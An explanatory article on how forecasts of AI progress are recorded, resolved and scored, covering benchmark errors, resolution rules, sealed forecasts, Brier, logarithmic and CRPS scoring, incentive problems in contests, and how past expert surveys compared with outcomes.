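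Since then, two of the survey's benchmarks have turned out to contain serious errors. In February 2026 OpenAI released an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems. Of the 138 problems it examined, all of which models often failed, at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions (The Decoder, *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*). That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 88% and the result was 80.9%, so the forecasters may have been roughly right about the models' ability but overestimated the tests' reliability. Faulty tests can't be the whole explanation, since Epoch AI had found that 87% of the problems had each been solved by at least one model.

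Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of its problems, and the hardest tier went from 50 problems to 43 (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*). If someone had forecast a score for the end of 2026 without naming a version, their forecast could now be judged against either the original or the corrected benchmark.

A different problem with METR's tests is that the best models are now too capable for them to measure reliably. In the May 2026 update of *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A prediction that AI will manage 24-hour tasks by 31 December 2026 could therefore come true without anyone being able to show it. Forecasters can prepare for this by including a separate probability, such as 20%, that the figure will be too high to measure.

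### How much help is allowed?

A system's score depends on how many attempts it gets, what tools it has and how much money is spent running it. The 2025 survey had different rules for different benchmarks. On RE-Bench, the organisers accepted a result in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet made 128 separate half-hour attempts at each problem and kept the best one. They allowed this because it cost less than paying human engineers to reach the same score, and because anyone working on the problem can use the program that scores the attempts.

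Binksmith and colleagues accepted only single-attempt scores on SWE-bench Verified. They explained that a programmer fixing a real fault doesn't have the hidden tests that pick out the best of several tries. They therefore didn't count o3's reported 71.7%, which they understood to be the best of five. The rule is sensible, but the table in Epoch AI's final analysis still lists 71.7% as the starting score after o3.

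The forecaster should also say how much human prompting and correction is acceptable, or at least require a full record of it. If a mathematician spots a mistake in an AI system's proof and the system then fixes it, people will disagree about whether the AI proved the theorem.

### When the source disappears

The survey's clearest failure was a question about persuasion. Under its original Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rated its models from low to critical on four kinds of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; persuasion; and autonomous action. At the end of 2024 the persuasion rating was medium. The organisers asked whether, by the end of 2025, OpenAI would report a model whose persuasion rating before safeguards was high or above.

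On 15 April 2025 OpenAI replaced the framework. The new *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, defined as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI decided that persuasion did not fit its criteria, and announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would handle persuasion by other means, such as its rules against using its products for political campaigning. The organisers could not resolve the question either way because there was no longer a rating to check.

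Two other questions were about whether the ratings for cybersecurity and autonomy would rise from low to medium. They could be judged only because both ratings rose before OpenAI abolished the medium level and split autonomy into several categories.

In May 2025 Binksmith and colleagues wrote that they would not be able to resolve the CBRN question, because OpenAI now tracked those risks differently. They later resolved it as "yes", and Epoch AI explained that GPT-5.2 seemed to have met the old definition of high risk. This was a reasonable decision, but anyone who had put a low probability on "yes" and read the May announcement could fairly complain.

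A fallback rule in the original question would have helped:

> If OpenAI stops rating persuasion before 31 December 2025, this question resolves according to the last rating it published. If OpenAI keeps the category but changes the levels, the organisers will compare its latest model with the definition of "high" that was in force on 30 November 2024.

Under this rule the persuasion question would have resolved as "no". Some people would object that OpenAI had merely stopped reporting. The organisers could instead have chosen to void the question, which is fairer to forecasters who were thinking about capabilities but discards their forecasts. Either rule is acceptable if forecasters know about it before they answer.

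### Who decides?

Even a carefully written question may need someone to interpret it. Eli Lifland, who helped run the 2025 survey, was in charge of resolving its questions and choosing how to score them. According to the AI Futures Project, he had committed to staying anonymous on the leaderboard. That removes the temptation to protect a public ranking, though a judge who has made forecasts may still prefer to have been right.

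Metaculus tries to limit what the judge has to decide by specifying in advance which outcomes count. On Manifold, a play-money market, the person who wrote a question normally resolves it, so traders also have to consider whether that person is reliable. Nuño Sempere's group wrote many of its AI questions to be judged by a "resolution council", a group of people who would agree on a best estimate of quantities that nobody publishes, such as total government spending on training AI.

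LEAP sometimes judges forecasts by a vote of its own panelists. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists for the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and for the year they expected this to happen if it did. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

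No public source will ever report that all this has happened, so a vote is a practical way to settle the question, and it lets the Institute reward accuracy. But panelists have to predict their colleagues' opinions as well as the technology, and everyone needs to use the same definition. A footnote in the Institute's summary describes AGI as a system that beats "the top human performance", which is a much higher bar than the 90th percentile.

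The panel also has to last. The Institute has planned its surveys for three years, and a vote in 2070 would need a successor.

### How a share of votes became a probability

An earlier LEAP question shows how easily people can misread a forecast about a vote. In its first survey, in 2025, the Institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI by the end of 2030. In the rapid one, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and develops new cures for cancer on its own. The Institute asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched what had happened. On average, the experts predicted that 23% of panelists would choose the rapid scenario.

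Murphy and colleagues reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress. But the experts had estimated a share of votes, not a probability. Someone who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that she will win the election.

A small calculation shows how far the two can differ. Suppose an expert thinks that rapid progress has a 20% chance. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to recognise it, and if it doesn't, she expects 10% of the panel to choose "rapid" anyway. The average share she should expect is

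0.20 × 90% + 0.80 × 10% = 26%.

Her best answer to the Institute's question is 26%, even though her probability of rapid progress is 20%. (This assumes that the Institute penalises the square of the error, as it did. If it had penalised the plain size of the error, her best answer would have been 10%.)

In November 2025, outside readers found two faults in the report. It had left out the words "best matching", although a panelist may choose the rapid scenario as the closest of three without thinking it describes the world well. The Institute agreed to fix this. The report had also confused shares with probabilities, which took longer to settle. By early December, the Institute had rewritten the sentence to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

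The correction fixed the report but couldn't change the answers already collected. The question and its scenarios took up three and a half pages, and at least one superforecaster on the panel admitted he had given his own probability by mistake. Nobody knows how many others did the same, so the 23% is a mixture of answers to different questions.

The Institute's researchers defended the design, saying that people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true and that a vote gives the Institute something to score. One of them also replied, fairly, that each of the report's five main findings rested on several pieces of evidence. The critics had noted that the disputed question was only one of 18. One critic suggested asking panelists for their own probability of each scenario and, separately, for their prediction of the vote. The Institute could then score the vote predictions, and readers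 would also see how likely panelists think each scenario is.

### Where to keep a forecast

The simplest place to keep a forecast is a public post. The author can edit or delete it, so a careful forecaster also saves a copy with an independent archive such as the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which records the date. The State of AI Report keeps its forecasts since 2018 on a single public page, along with its own verdicts, but a reader who wants to check the original wording still needs to look at each year's report.

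The sources a forecast question depends on need to be archived along with the forecast, because a company can rewrite its own web pages. ConductAtlas (2026) holds a copy of an OpenAI safety page from 9 July 2026, with a digital fingerprint that would reveal any later change to the copy. The fingerprint is more convincing if someone outside the archive also has a record of it, because the archive could replace both the copy and the fingerprint.

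Forecasting platforms store each forecast with its date and resolution criteria, but they can't make people take part. AI Digest put its 2025 questions on Manifold and Metaculus as well as on its own site, and the saved copy of Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* shows only three to five forecasters on each of the questions it displays. AI Digest's original *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* attracted far more people, but it kept their answers private by default and identified them on the leaderboard by a random code unless they chose to show their names.

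Personal tools suit people who mainly want to learn from their own mistakes. Fatebook, for example, lets a user enter a question, a probability and a date, then prompts the user for the outcome on that date and charts their calibration. A private record is good practice, but it gives outsiders no evidence unless the user shares all of it.

A public bet names both sides and gives each a reason to insist on clear terms. In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. In the test, judges try to tell a machine from a person through conversation. The two men agreed on three judges, three human competitors and two-hour interviews. The non-profit Long Now Foundation publishes the terms on its Long Bets site and will give the $20,000 stake to the winner's chosen charity.

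Readers can also infer something about the bettors' confidence from the odds. At the end of 2024, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage bet the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus that AI would be able to do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. Brundage will give $20,000 to charity if he loses, and Marcus will give $2,000 if Brundage wins. On money alone, the bet is worth taking for Brundage only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 91% (20,000 ÷ 22,000). His actual estimate could be much higher, or it could be lower if he also bet for publicity or fun, so a bettor who wants to leave a useful record should also write down a probability.

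### Sealed forecasts

Forecasters who want to keep a prediction secret now but prove later that they made it can use a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a text. A widely used method called SHA-256 turns any text into a string of 64 characters. Changing even one letter to a capital produces a completely different string. The fingerprint of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Anyone who has the text can calculate its fingerprint, but there is no known practical way to work backwards from the fingerprint to the text or to find a second text that matches.

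Suppose that the employee from the previous section, who knows that an unreleased model has scored 85% on LedgerTest, wants to record an honest forecast. She could do it in four steps:

1. She writes "I think there is a 98% chance that the top LedgerTest score will be 80% or higher on 31 December 2027", followed by the resolution criterion and a long string of random characters.
2. She calculates the hash of the whole text and posts it publicly, where an independent archive records the date.
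3. She keeps an exact copy of the text, because changing even a space would change the hash.
4. In January 2028 she publishes the text, and anyone can calculate its hash and compare it with the one she posted.

The random characters prevent guessing. Without them, a curious colleague who suspected the wording could try every whole percentage from 0 to 100 and see which one produced the posted hash. (She should still check her employer's rules, since the text may contain confidential information when she reveals it.)

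A hash proves that a text existed by a certain date, but it doesn't show how many other texts the author sealed. Suppose someone picks five yes-or-no questions about AI in 2027 and seals 32 forecasts, one for each possible combination of answers. One of them must be right on all five. If the author reveals only that one, it will look like remarkable foresight, because a single forecast made by tossing coins would have only a 1 in 32 chance of doing so well.

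To prevent selective reporting of forecasts that came true, the author can number all the forecasts in one file, publish the file's hash, and announce how many forecasts it contains and when it will be opened. Readers should then count any forecast the author fails to reveal as a miss. This doesn't stop someone from posting 32 files under 32 names, so a sealed forecast is most convincing when it comes from an identifiable person who has promised in advance to open everything.

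## How are recorded forecasts scored?

Once a judge has settled a question, the grader calculates a score from the forecast probability and the outcome. Graders usually prefer a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. Counting how often a forecaster was on the right side of 50% would give a forecast of 51% the same credit as one of 99%, so forecasters would have no reason to report how sure they are.

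### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

The *Brier score* comes from weather forecasting, where Glenn Brier proposed it in 1950. It is the squared difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

(p − y)²

A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible forecast scores 1, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. (Some platforms add the same quantity for the "no" side, which doubles every score.)

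Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability *q* but says *p*. The score she should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

She can't change the first term, which comes from the uncertainty of the event. The second term is zero only if she says what she believes. If she believes 70% and says so, she expects a score of 0.21. If she says 90% to sound more decisive, she expects 0.25, the same score someone gets by always saying 50%.

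The *logarithmic score* is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, so it is ln(p) after a "yes" and ln(1 − p) after a "no". It is never above zero, and higher is better. If the forecaster believes the probability of "yes" is q, the expected score is q ln(p) + (1 − q) ln(1 − p), which is highest where its slope, q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), equals zero. That happens only at p = q, so forecasters again get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe.

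The two rules differ most when someone is confident and wrong. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it 1% gets a Brier score of 0.98, and one who gave it 0.01% gets 0.9998, which is almost the same. Their logarithmic scores are −4.6 and −9.2. A forecaster who said 0% gets minus infinity, and their average stays there however well they do later. The logarithmic score therefore distinguishes better between very small probabilities, but a single mistake by a judge can ruin a forecaster's average. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out that such mistakes are a real problem on forecasting platforms. If judges get 2% of questions wrong, even a forecaster who is certain should say 98%.

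Calibration alone can't replace these scores. Paleka and colleagues imagine 100 cardinals choosing one of themselves as pope. A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about who is more likely to be chosen. A second forecaster gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to each of the rest. Her calibration looks worse, because one in five of her 10% forecasts came true, but her forecast is more useful. It also has the better Brier score, at about 0.0085 against 0.0099.

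### Three forecasts about OpenAI

The AI Digest survey's organisers resolved three of their four questions about OpenAI's risk ratings, all as "yes". Epoch AI reported the median probability that participants had given to each rise in rating.

| Risk area | Median forecast | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 60% | 0.1600 | −0.51 |
| CBRN | 30% | 0.4900 | −1.20 |
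| Model autonomy | 65% | 0.1225 | −0.43 |
| Mean | | 0.2575 | −0.72 |
| Always saying 50% | | 0.2500 | −0.69 |

The median forecasts scored slightly worse than a constant forecast of 50%, whichever scoring rule the grader uses. This does not show that the participants knew nothing about OpenAI's risk levels.

Suppose the three probabilities had been exactly right and the events independent. In five of the eight possible combinations of outcomes, the mean Brier score is above 0.25. One of those five would occur about 40% of the time, and a forecaster who knew the true probabilities would then score worse than someone who always says 50%.

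The result also depends on the judges. The mean score would have been 0.14 without the CBRN question, on which the judges changed their minds. The median forecast on the persuasion question was 40%. If a fallback rule had resolved that question as "no", the mean score for all four questions would have been 0.23, a little better than 0.25.

### Forecasts of a quantity

When people forecast a number, such as a benchmark score, the simplest check is *interval coverage*, the share of their intervals that contain the answer. Participants in the AI Digest survey could add an 80% credible interval to their numerical forecasts. Coverage ranged from 57.7% on the revenue of AI companies to 87.0% on SWE-bench Verified. Across all seven questions, about 700 of the 906 intervals (77%) contained the answer.

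That is close to 80%, but the 906 intervals concern only seven outcomes. Revenue grew faster than almost anyone expected, so dozens of people missed on that one outcome. If it had grown more slowly, the same people would have looked much better calibrated.

Nicholas Carlini found a way to detect overconfidence before any outcome is known. One question in his survey asked what share of the other participants the best AI system would beat in a well-known programming contest, and readers answered with a range that they were 90% sure of. Many of the ranges were narrow and conflicted with each other. For example, 40% to 60% and 80% to 95% can't both be right. When Carlini plotted the answers, he saw that no possible result would fall within more than half of the ranges.

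One such question doesn't quite prove that the group was overconfident. The survey had about 15 questions of this form, so a group with 50% coverage on one could still reach 90% overall by averaging about 93% on the rest. But Carlini reports the same overconfidence on all the questions, which makes such an average very unlikely. Some people may have filled in the form quickly, though answering "0 to 100" would have taken even less effort. Carlini doesn't appear to have published scores for the answers since then.

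Coverage is easy to game. A forecaster can get exactly 90% coverage by giving absurdly wide intervals on nine questions and an absurdly narrow one on the tenth. Coverage also doesn't measure how far outside an interval an outcome fell, or where it fell inside one.

A grader can learn more from the outcome's *percentile*, which is the share of the forecaster's probability that lay below it. The LedgerTest forecaster in the first section put 65% on a top score of at least 80%, and gave a 90% interval of 66% to 95%. If the interval leaves 5% on each side, the forecast puts 5% of the probability below 66% and 35% below 80%. The actual score was 74%. If we draw a straight line between those two points, 74% falls at about the 22nd percentile, which is lower than expected but not surprisingly low.

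Over many questions, outcomes should fall evenly across a calibrated forecaster's percentiles, from 0 to 100. If most fall above the 50th percentile, the forecaster tends to guess too low. If they cluster at both ends, the forecaster's intervals are too narrow, and if they cluster in the middle, the intervals are too wide.

The *continuous ranked probability score*, or CRPS, combines all this in one number:

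CRPS(F, x) = ∫ [F(z) − 1(z ≥ x)]² dz

Here F(z) is the probability that the forecaster gave to a result of *z* or less, and *x* is the actual result. The term 1(z ≥ x) equals 1 when *z* is at or above the actual result and 0 otherwise. For each *z*, the squared bracket is the Brier score for the question "Will the result be *z* or less?" The integral adds up those scores over every possible *z*. A lower total is better, and forecasters again do best by reporting their honest probabilities, because that is the best strategy for each question in the sum.

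The LedgerTest forecast gets a CRPS of about 5.5 if its probability is spread evenly between the stated points, with the starting score of 41 and the maximum of 100 as the endpoints. A prediction of exactly 84, roughly the middle of the same forecast, would get 10, because the CRPS of a single number is the size of its error. A forecast that treated every score from 0 to 100 as equally likely would get about 14. The forecaster did better than both by giving a fairly narrow range that still allowed for some doubt.

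The CRPS is measured in the units of the question, which makes it hard to average scores across questions. A simple average would treat an error of 5 points on a benchmark and one of $5 billion in revenue as equal, even though they may not be equally bad. Graders therefore usually rescale the scores or compare forecasters question by question.

### How many questions does a record need?

Suppose a forecaster's 90% intervals contain the answer only 70% of the time in the long run. She is badly overconfident, but a short record may not show it. The table gives the chance that she and a calibrated forecaster would each reach a given pass mark, if the questions are independent.

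| Questions | Pass mark | Overconfident forecaster passes | Calibrated forecaster passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 15% | 74% |
| 20 | 17 | 11% | 87% |
| 50 | 41 | 4% | 98% |

Ten questions therefore leave a lot of room for luck, especially when many people take part. If 400 equally overconfident people each answered ten questions, about 11 would get all ten right, and people would remember those 11.

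Smaller differences take more forecasts to detect. If events that someone calls 60% likely happen 70% of the time, a grader needs about 180 of that person's 60% forecasts to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Few researchers will ever make that many 60% forecasts about AI.

Comparing two forecasters is also hard. *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World* describes a simulation in which one forecaster gives the true probabilities and the other's probabilities contain random errors. According to a comment on the simulation, in one case the difference between them would be statistically significant less than half the time, even with 100 questions. The commenter reasonably concluded that the difference in skill must have been small in that case, but the difference may well also be small when people are deciding which of two respected researchers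 to trust.

Metaculus has had the same trouble with real questions. Wilson and Bash, who work there, compared a team of AI forecasting programs with a team of professional forecasters on 96 questions in the first quarter of 2025. The programs scored 17.7 points worse on Metaculus's scale, with a 95% confidence interval of 7.0 to 28.3 points. *AI forecasting in 2026* records that they had been only 8.9 points behind in the previous quarter. The first-quarter result was enough to show that the professionals were better, but not whether the gap was growing or shrinking. Wilson and Bash noted that the real gap might have been about 10 points throughout.

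All these calculations assume that questions are independent, but questions about AI usually aren't. A single advance in training can raise scores in mathematics, programming and computer use together, so whether a person expected that advance can determine how well they do on all of those questions. Epoch AI found that scores on the AI Digest survey's benchmarks were strongly related. The cybersecurity and autonomy ratings are also linked, since both depend heavily on how well a model can code and use a computer.

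If every pair of *n* questions has the same correlation ρ, the record is worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent questions. With a correlation of 0.5, ten questions are worth about 1.8. Adding more helps surprisingly little, because the formula never goes above 1/ρ, which here is 2. To escape this limit, a forecaster has to make predictions about different subjects or in different years, so that they don't all depend on the same advance.

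### What should a score be compared with?

The survey's medians had a Brier score of 0.2575, slightly worse than the 0.25 of someone who always says 50%. Another sensible baseline is someone who believed that companies rarely change their risk ratings. That person might have given each of the three increases a 10% chance, and would have scored 0.81. Graders often express the comparison as a *skill score*, which is 1 minus the forecaster's score divided by the baseline's. The medians have a skill score of −3% against the first baseline and +68% against the second. With so few questions, neither figure means much, but a grader who picks the baseline after seeing the outcomes can clearly reach almost any verdict. For benchmark scores and revenue, extending the recent trend is usually a more demanding baseline than assuming no change.

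The choice of questions matters as much as the choice of baseline, because an excellent average may simply reflect easy questions, as with the 25-year forecasts of world politics. A forecaster who knows an event's true probability *b* exactly still expects a Brier score of b(1 − b). That is 0.25 for an event that is as likely as not, but only 0.0475 for one with a 5% chance.

Paleka and colleagues give an example of how an average Brier score, where lower is better, can mislead. Fifty questions have a true probability of 50%, and another 50 ask about rare events with a true probability of 5%. One forecaster predicts the rare events perfectly but answers 50% on all the other questions, and her average score is about 0.125. Another answers 5% for every rare event but improves her score on the 50% questions from 0.25 to 0.15, and her average is about 0.1. The second forecaster ranks higher,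 although many people would rather have had advance warning of the rare events.

Forecasters who are judged by their average Brier score have a reason to avoid hard questions. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, prove that someone with an average score of 0.16 should skip every question whose probability is between 20% and 80%, even if she knows the probability exactly, because answering would on average make her score worse. This is a particular problem for voluntary records, in which researchers choose their own questions and can look better by making many safe predictions than by making a few interesting ones.

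One remedy is to adjust scores for question difficulty. Epoch AI explains that ForecastBench, a continuing test of AI systems' forecasts, uses an adjusted index on which 100% is perfect and 50% is what an uninformed guesser would get. Another remedy is to compare people only with others who answered the same questions. They also need to have had the same information, so people who answered the AI Digest survey before the o3 announcement shouldn't be ranked with those who answered after it.

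Peer comparison also lets people do well by copying others. If two people forecast 20% and 80% and the event happens, their Brier scores are 0.64 and 0.04, an average of 0.34. Their average forecast, 50%, scores a better 0.25. Because the Brier score squares the error, the average forecast always scores at least as well as the forecasters do on average. Someone who copies it on every question will therefore beat the average participant without thinking about the questions. Sempere and Lawsen report that one of them, then among the top 50 forecasters on Metaculus, thought a newcomer could reach the top 100 within a few months by copying the community's median.

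Platforms also have to decide whether to rank forecasters by total or average score. Wilson and Bash explain that Metaculus used the total in its tournament to encourage participants to answer more questions. Several programs with high averages missed the top five because they answered too few questions. Ranking by average would have rewarded them for what may have been a short run of luck.

### Dates that have not arrived

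Many forecasts about AI concern the date of an event that hasn't happened yet. A forecast of a date normally implies a probability that the event will have happened by now, and a grader can score that probability. People often overlook this and treat these forecasts as impossible to score until the event happens, which could take decades.

Suppose that in December 2026 two researchers, Ana and Ben, forecast when the top LedgerTest score will first reach 95%.

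| | By the end of 2027 | By the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40% | 80% |
| Ben | 10% | 30% |

At the end of 2027, no model has reached 95%. Ana's Brier score for "by the end of 2027" is 0.16 and Ben's is 0.01, so Ben is ahead. Then a model reaches 95% in March 2028. For "by the end of 2028", Ana gets 0.04 and Ben gets 0.49. Her total is now 0.20 and his is 0.50, so she is ahead. Ben's earlier lead was real but provisional, and anyone reporting it should have given its date.

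A grader who repeats this every year will count much of the same evidence several times, since an event that hasn't happened by 2028 can't have happened by 2027 either. The logarithmic score can avoid this. If nothing had happened by the end of 2028, Ana's score for the first year would be ln(0.6), or −0.51. Her forecast implies a 67% chance of success in the second year if there was none in the first, so the second year would add ln(0.33), or −1.10. The total, −1.61, equals ln(0.2), the score she would get if the grader scored the forecast only once, at the end of 2028.

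This works only if the forecaster has given enough of the distribution. If the forecast is only "a 50% chance by 2035", the grader could draw a curve through that point, but two reasonable curves might give very different probabilities for an earlier year such as 2027. A forecaster can prevent this by giving dates for a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance or, better, a probability for each of the next few years.

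The grader should also set the scoring dates in advance and score every forecast on those dates. Otherwise, people will tend to grade predictions when something exciting happens, which favours those who expected fast progress. If a forecast says a milestone will arrive by 31 December, a grader can mark it correct as soon as the milestone arrives, but can't mark it wrong until the deadline.

Suppose two people forecast whether AI will reach each of ten milestones during a year. An optimist gives each milestone an 80% chance, and a sceptic gives each 40%. By August, AI has reached four of them, and someone grades the forecasts for those four because only their outcomes are known. The optimist's mean Brier score is 0.04 and the sceptic's is 0.36. By the end of the year, AI has reached one more milestone and missed the other five. Over all ten, the optimist's mean is 0.34 and the sceptic's is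 0.26.

In August 2026, Ajeya Cotra reviewed ten of her predictions for the year in *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). She included the milestones that AI had not reached, which is much better than listing only the successes, but none of them could count as a miss before the year ended.

Grading forecasts early creates a bias towards whichever answer can be confirmed first. For AI milestones that is usually "yes", but it can be "no". Paleka and colleagues give the example of asking in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. Anyone who finds that question already settled in 2025 can work out that the answer is "no", because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the date of the test. They found that at least 10% of the questions in one set used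 to test AI forecasters broke this rule.

A badly designed scoring rule can build the same bias into a whole platform. Sempere and Lawsen found one on Good Judgment Open, the company Good Judgment's public forecasting site. The site averaged a forecaster's Brier scores over the time that a question was open. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening in exactly two weeks, and if it doesn't, the question stays open for a year and resolves as "no". If the event happens, the first two weeks make up the forecaster's entire score. If it doesn't, they make up only 2/52 of it. Assuming she says 0% after the two weeks have passed, the expected score for saying *p* during them is

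0.1(1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52)p²,

which is lowest when *p* is about 74%. A forecaster who believed 10% would get the best expected score by saying 74%. The site could have removed the distortion by dividing by the planned length of the question instead of the time it actually stayed open.

### When only the winner gets a prize

Contests can give forecasters a reason to misreport their beliefs, even when the scoring rule is proper. Under a proper rule, forecasters get the best score on average by reporting the probabilities they believe. But a contestant who wants to win has to score better than everyone else, and reporting different probabilities can improve the chance of doing that.

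*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman et al., 2021) gives an example in which two people forecast one event and only the better score wins a prize. One believes the event has an 80% chance, and her rival says 90%. If she says 80%, she wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she says 95%, she wins if the event happens, so she thinks she has an 80% chance of winning. Exaggerating quadruples her estimated chance of the prize, even though it makes her expected Brier score worse.

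Some contestants choose their forecasts to win the contest rather than to be accurate. Witkowski and colleagues quote the winner of a 2017 contest on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions. He had built one model of which college basketball teams would win and another of what his competitors were likely to submit, then looked for the entry most likely to finish in the top five. The winner of a 2022 forecasting contest likewise said he had tried to maximise his chance of winning, not the chance that each answer would be right.

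Forecasters have the strongest incentive to misreport their beliefs when there are few questions. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a contest with five numerical questions, in which a perfect forecaster faced 30 opponents of varying skill. She knew the exact distribution from which each answer would be drawn. When she reported those distributions honestly, she finished in the top three 13.46% of the time. Luck alone would have put her there about 10% of the time (3/31), so perfect knowledge helped her only a little in such a short contest. She raised her chance to 17.3% by misstating her uncertainty on two of the questions. In their simulations, the gain from distorting a single forecast became much smaller after about ten questions.

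Contests about AI are especially prone to this because their questions are correlated. A contestant can bet that the next generation of models will do very well and forecast high scores on everything. If she is right, she will probably finish near the top, and if she is wrong, she will finish near the bottom, which is no worse for her than finishing in the middle. With hundreds of contestants making such bets in both directions, the leaders will tend to be people who were overconfident in the direction that happened to be right. Readers who treat the winner's next forecast as the best available will be relying on someone who is probably still overconfident.

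Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a single winner can strictly reward honesty if the scores alone determine who wins. They propose a lottery in which a better score gives a forecaster a better chance of the prize. With two forecasters and one event, each person's chance is half of (1 + the other person's Brier score − their own). If the forecasters say 80% and 90% and the event happens, their scores are 0.04 and 0.01, so their chances are 48.5% and 51.5%. Neither can improve her expected chance by exaggerating, but the prize depends almost entirely on the draw. For contests with many independent events, they suggest holding a separate lottery for each event and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The best forecaster then becomes more likely to win as the number of events grows.

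## How have group forecasts of AI progress compared with what happened?

In five projects that have collected checkable forecasts since 2016, groups of forecasters have usually underestimated AI progress in language, mathematics and code. They have sometimes overestimated progress in robotics and image recognition, as well as public alarm about AI. The questions and forecasters differed between projects, so comparing their scores directly would not reliably show a trend.

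### The AI Impacts surveys, 2016 to 2024

In 2016 AI Impacts and its collaborators surveyed researchers who had published at the 2015 NeurIPS and ICML conferences, and 352 responded. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported the results, acknowledged that political experts' forecasts had been less accurate than crude extrapolation in Tetlock's study. But it gave a reason to hope that AI researchers would do better. Although individual breakthroughs are unpredictable, progress in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy had been very regular over long periods, and so had AI scores in games and computer vision.

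Many of the survey's milestones were forecast to arrive within ten years, so other people could soon check them. In early 2023, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (Levermore, 2023) graded the median forecasts for 32 tasks. The surveyed researchers had estimated how many years it would take for each task to have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being "feasible", meaning that one of the best-funded laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to. Levermore couldn't observe what laboratories were able to do but hadn't tried, so he counted only tasks that an AI system had publicly completed. Because a feasible task might take up to a year to complete, he compared the tasks completed 6.5 years after the survey with the forecasts of what would be feasible after 5.5 years.

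He judged that AI had done 10 of the 32 tasks, and he estimated that the forecasts implied about 9. Many of his judgments were debatable, and he was 90% sure that the true count was between 7 and 15.

The total was accurate partly because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. AI had advanced faster than the researchers expected at producing text and code, and more slowly at playing games and controlling robots. For example, the 2017 paper predicted that AI would match people at writing high-school essays by 2026, but GPT-4 could do it in 2023.

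The forecasts for individual tasks look less impressive than the total. Levermore gave them a Brier score of 0.19, though his text on AI Impacts' main site has 0.21. Someone who knew in 2016 that AI would do 10 of the 32 tasks, but not which ones, could have given every task a 31% chance and scored 0.21. The researchers did about as well, or slightly better. However, they didn't know the total, and Levermore's method was harsh. If they gave a task 10% after three years and 50% after ten, he counted their forecast for 5.5 years as 10%, when a smooth curve would have put it in between.

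Levermore also shuffled the forecasts at random among the tasks, and the score worsened to 0.31. This suggests that the researchers had some idea of which tasks AI would manage first, but shuffled forecasts are easy to beat because they assign confident probabilities to the wrong tasks.

Other respondents in 2016 estimated the chance that AI would be able to do each task within 10, 20 and 50 years. The ten-year period ended in 2026, and nobody appears to have graded the ten-year estimates yet.

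AI Impacts repeated the survey in mid-2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to Cotra and Piper in Planned Obsolescence, the researchers did worse this time. They expected AI to take years to write an essay for a high-school history class or to answer factual questions better than an expert using a search engine, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 did both within months. These forecasts were wrong, but Cotra and Piper were writing only about a year after the survey, too early for almost any milestone to have arrived later than forecast.

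The 2023 round was much larger, with answers from 2,778 researchers (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). Its questions were almost identical to those of the earlier rounds (AI Impacts, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023), so the forecast dates can be compared. The fourth and latest round took place in December 2024, but AI Impacts didn't publish it until September 2026. An article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), lists the year by which each round gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence. AI Impacts defines this as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

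| Survey | Year of a 50% chance | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

Nobody can score these dates yet, but the revisions are weak evidence that researchers adjust too slowly. If researchers made good use of the evidence available in each round, new evidence should move the date later about as often as earlier. All three revisions moved it earlier, but three moves in the same direction would happen by chance a quarter of the time (two of the eight possible patterns). Most of the change also came in one step, between 2022 and 2023, and the people answering were not the same.

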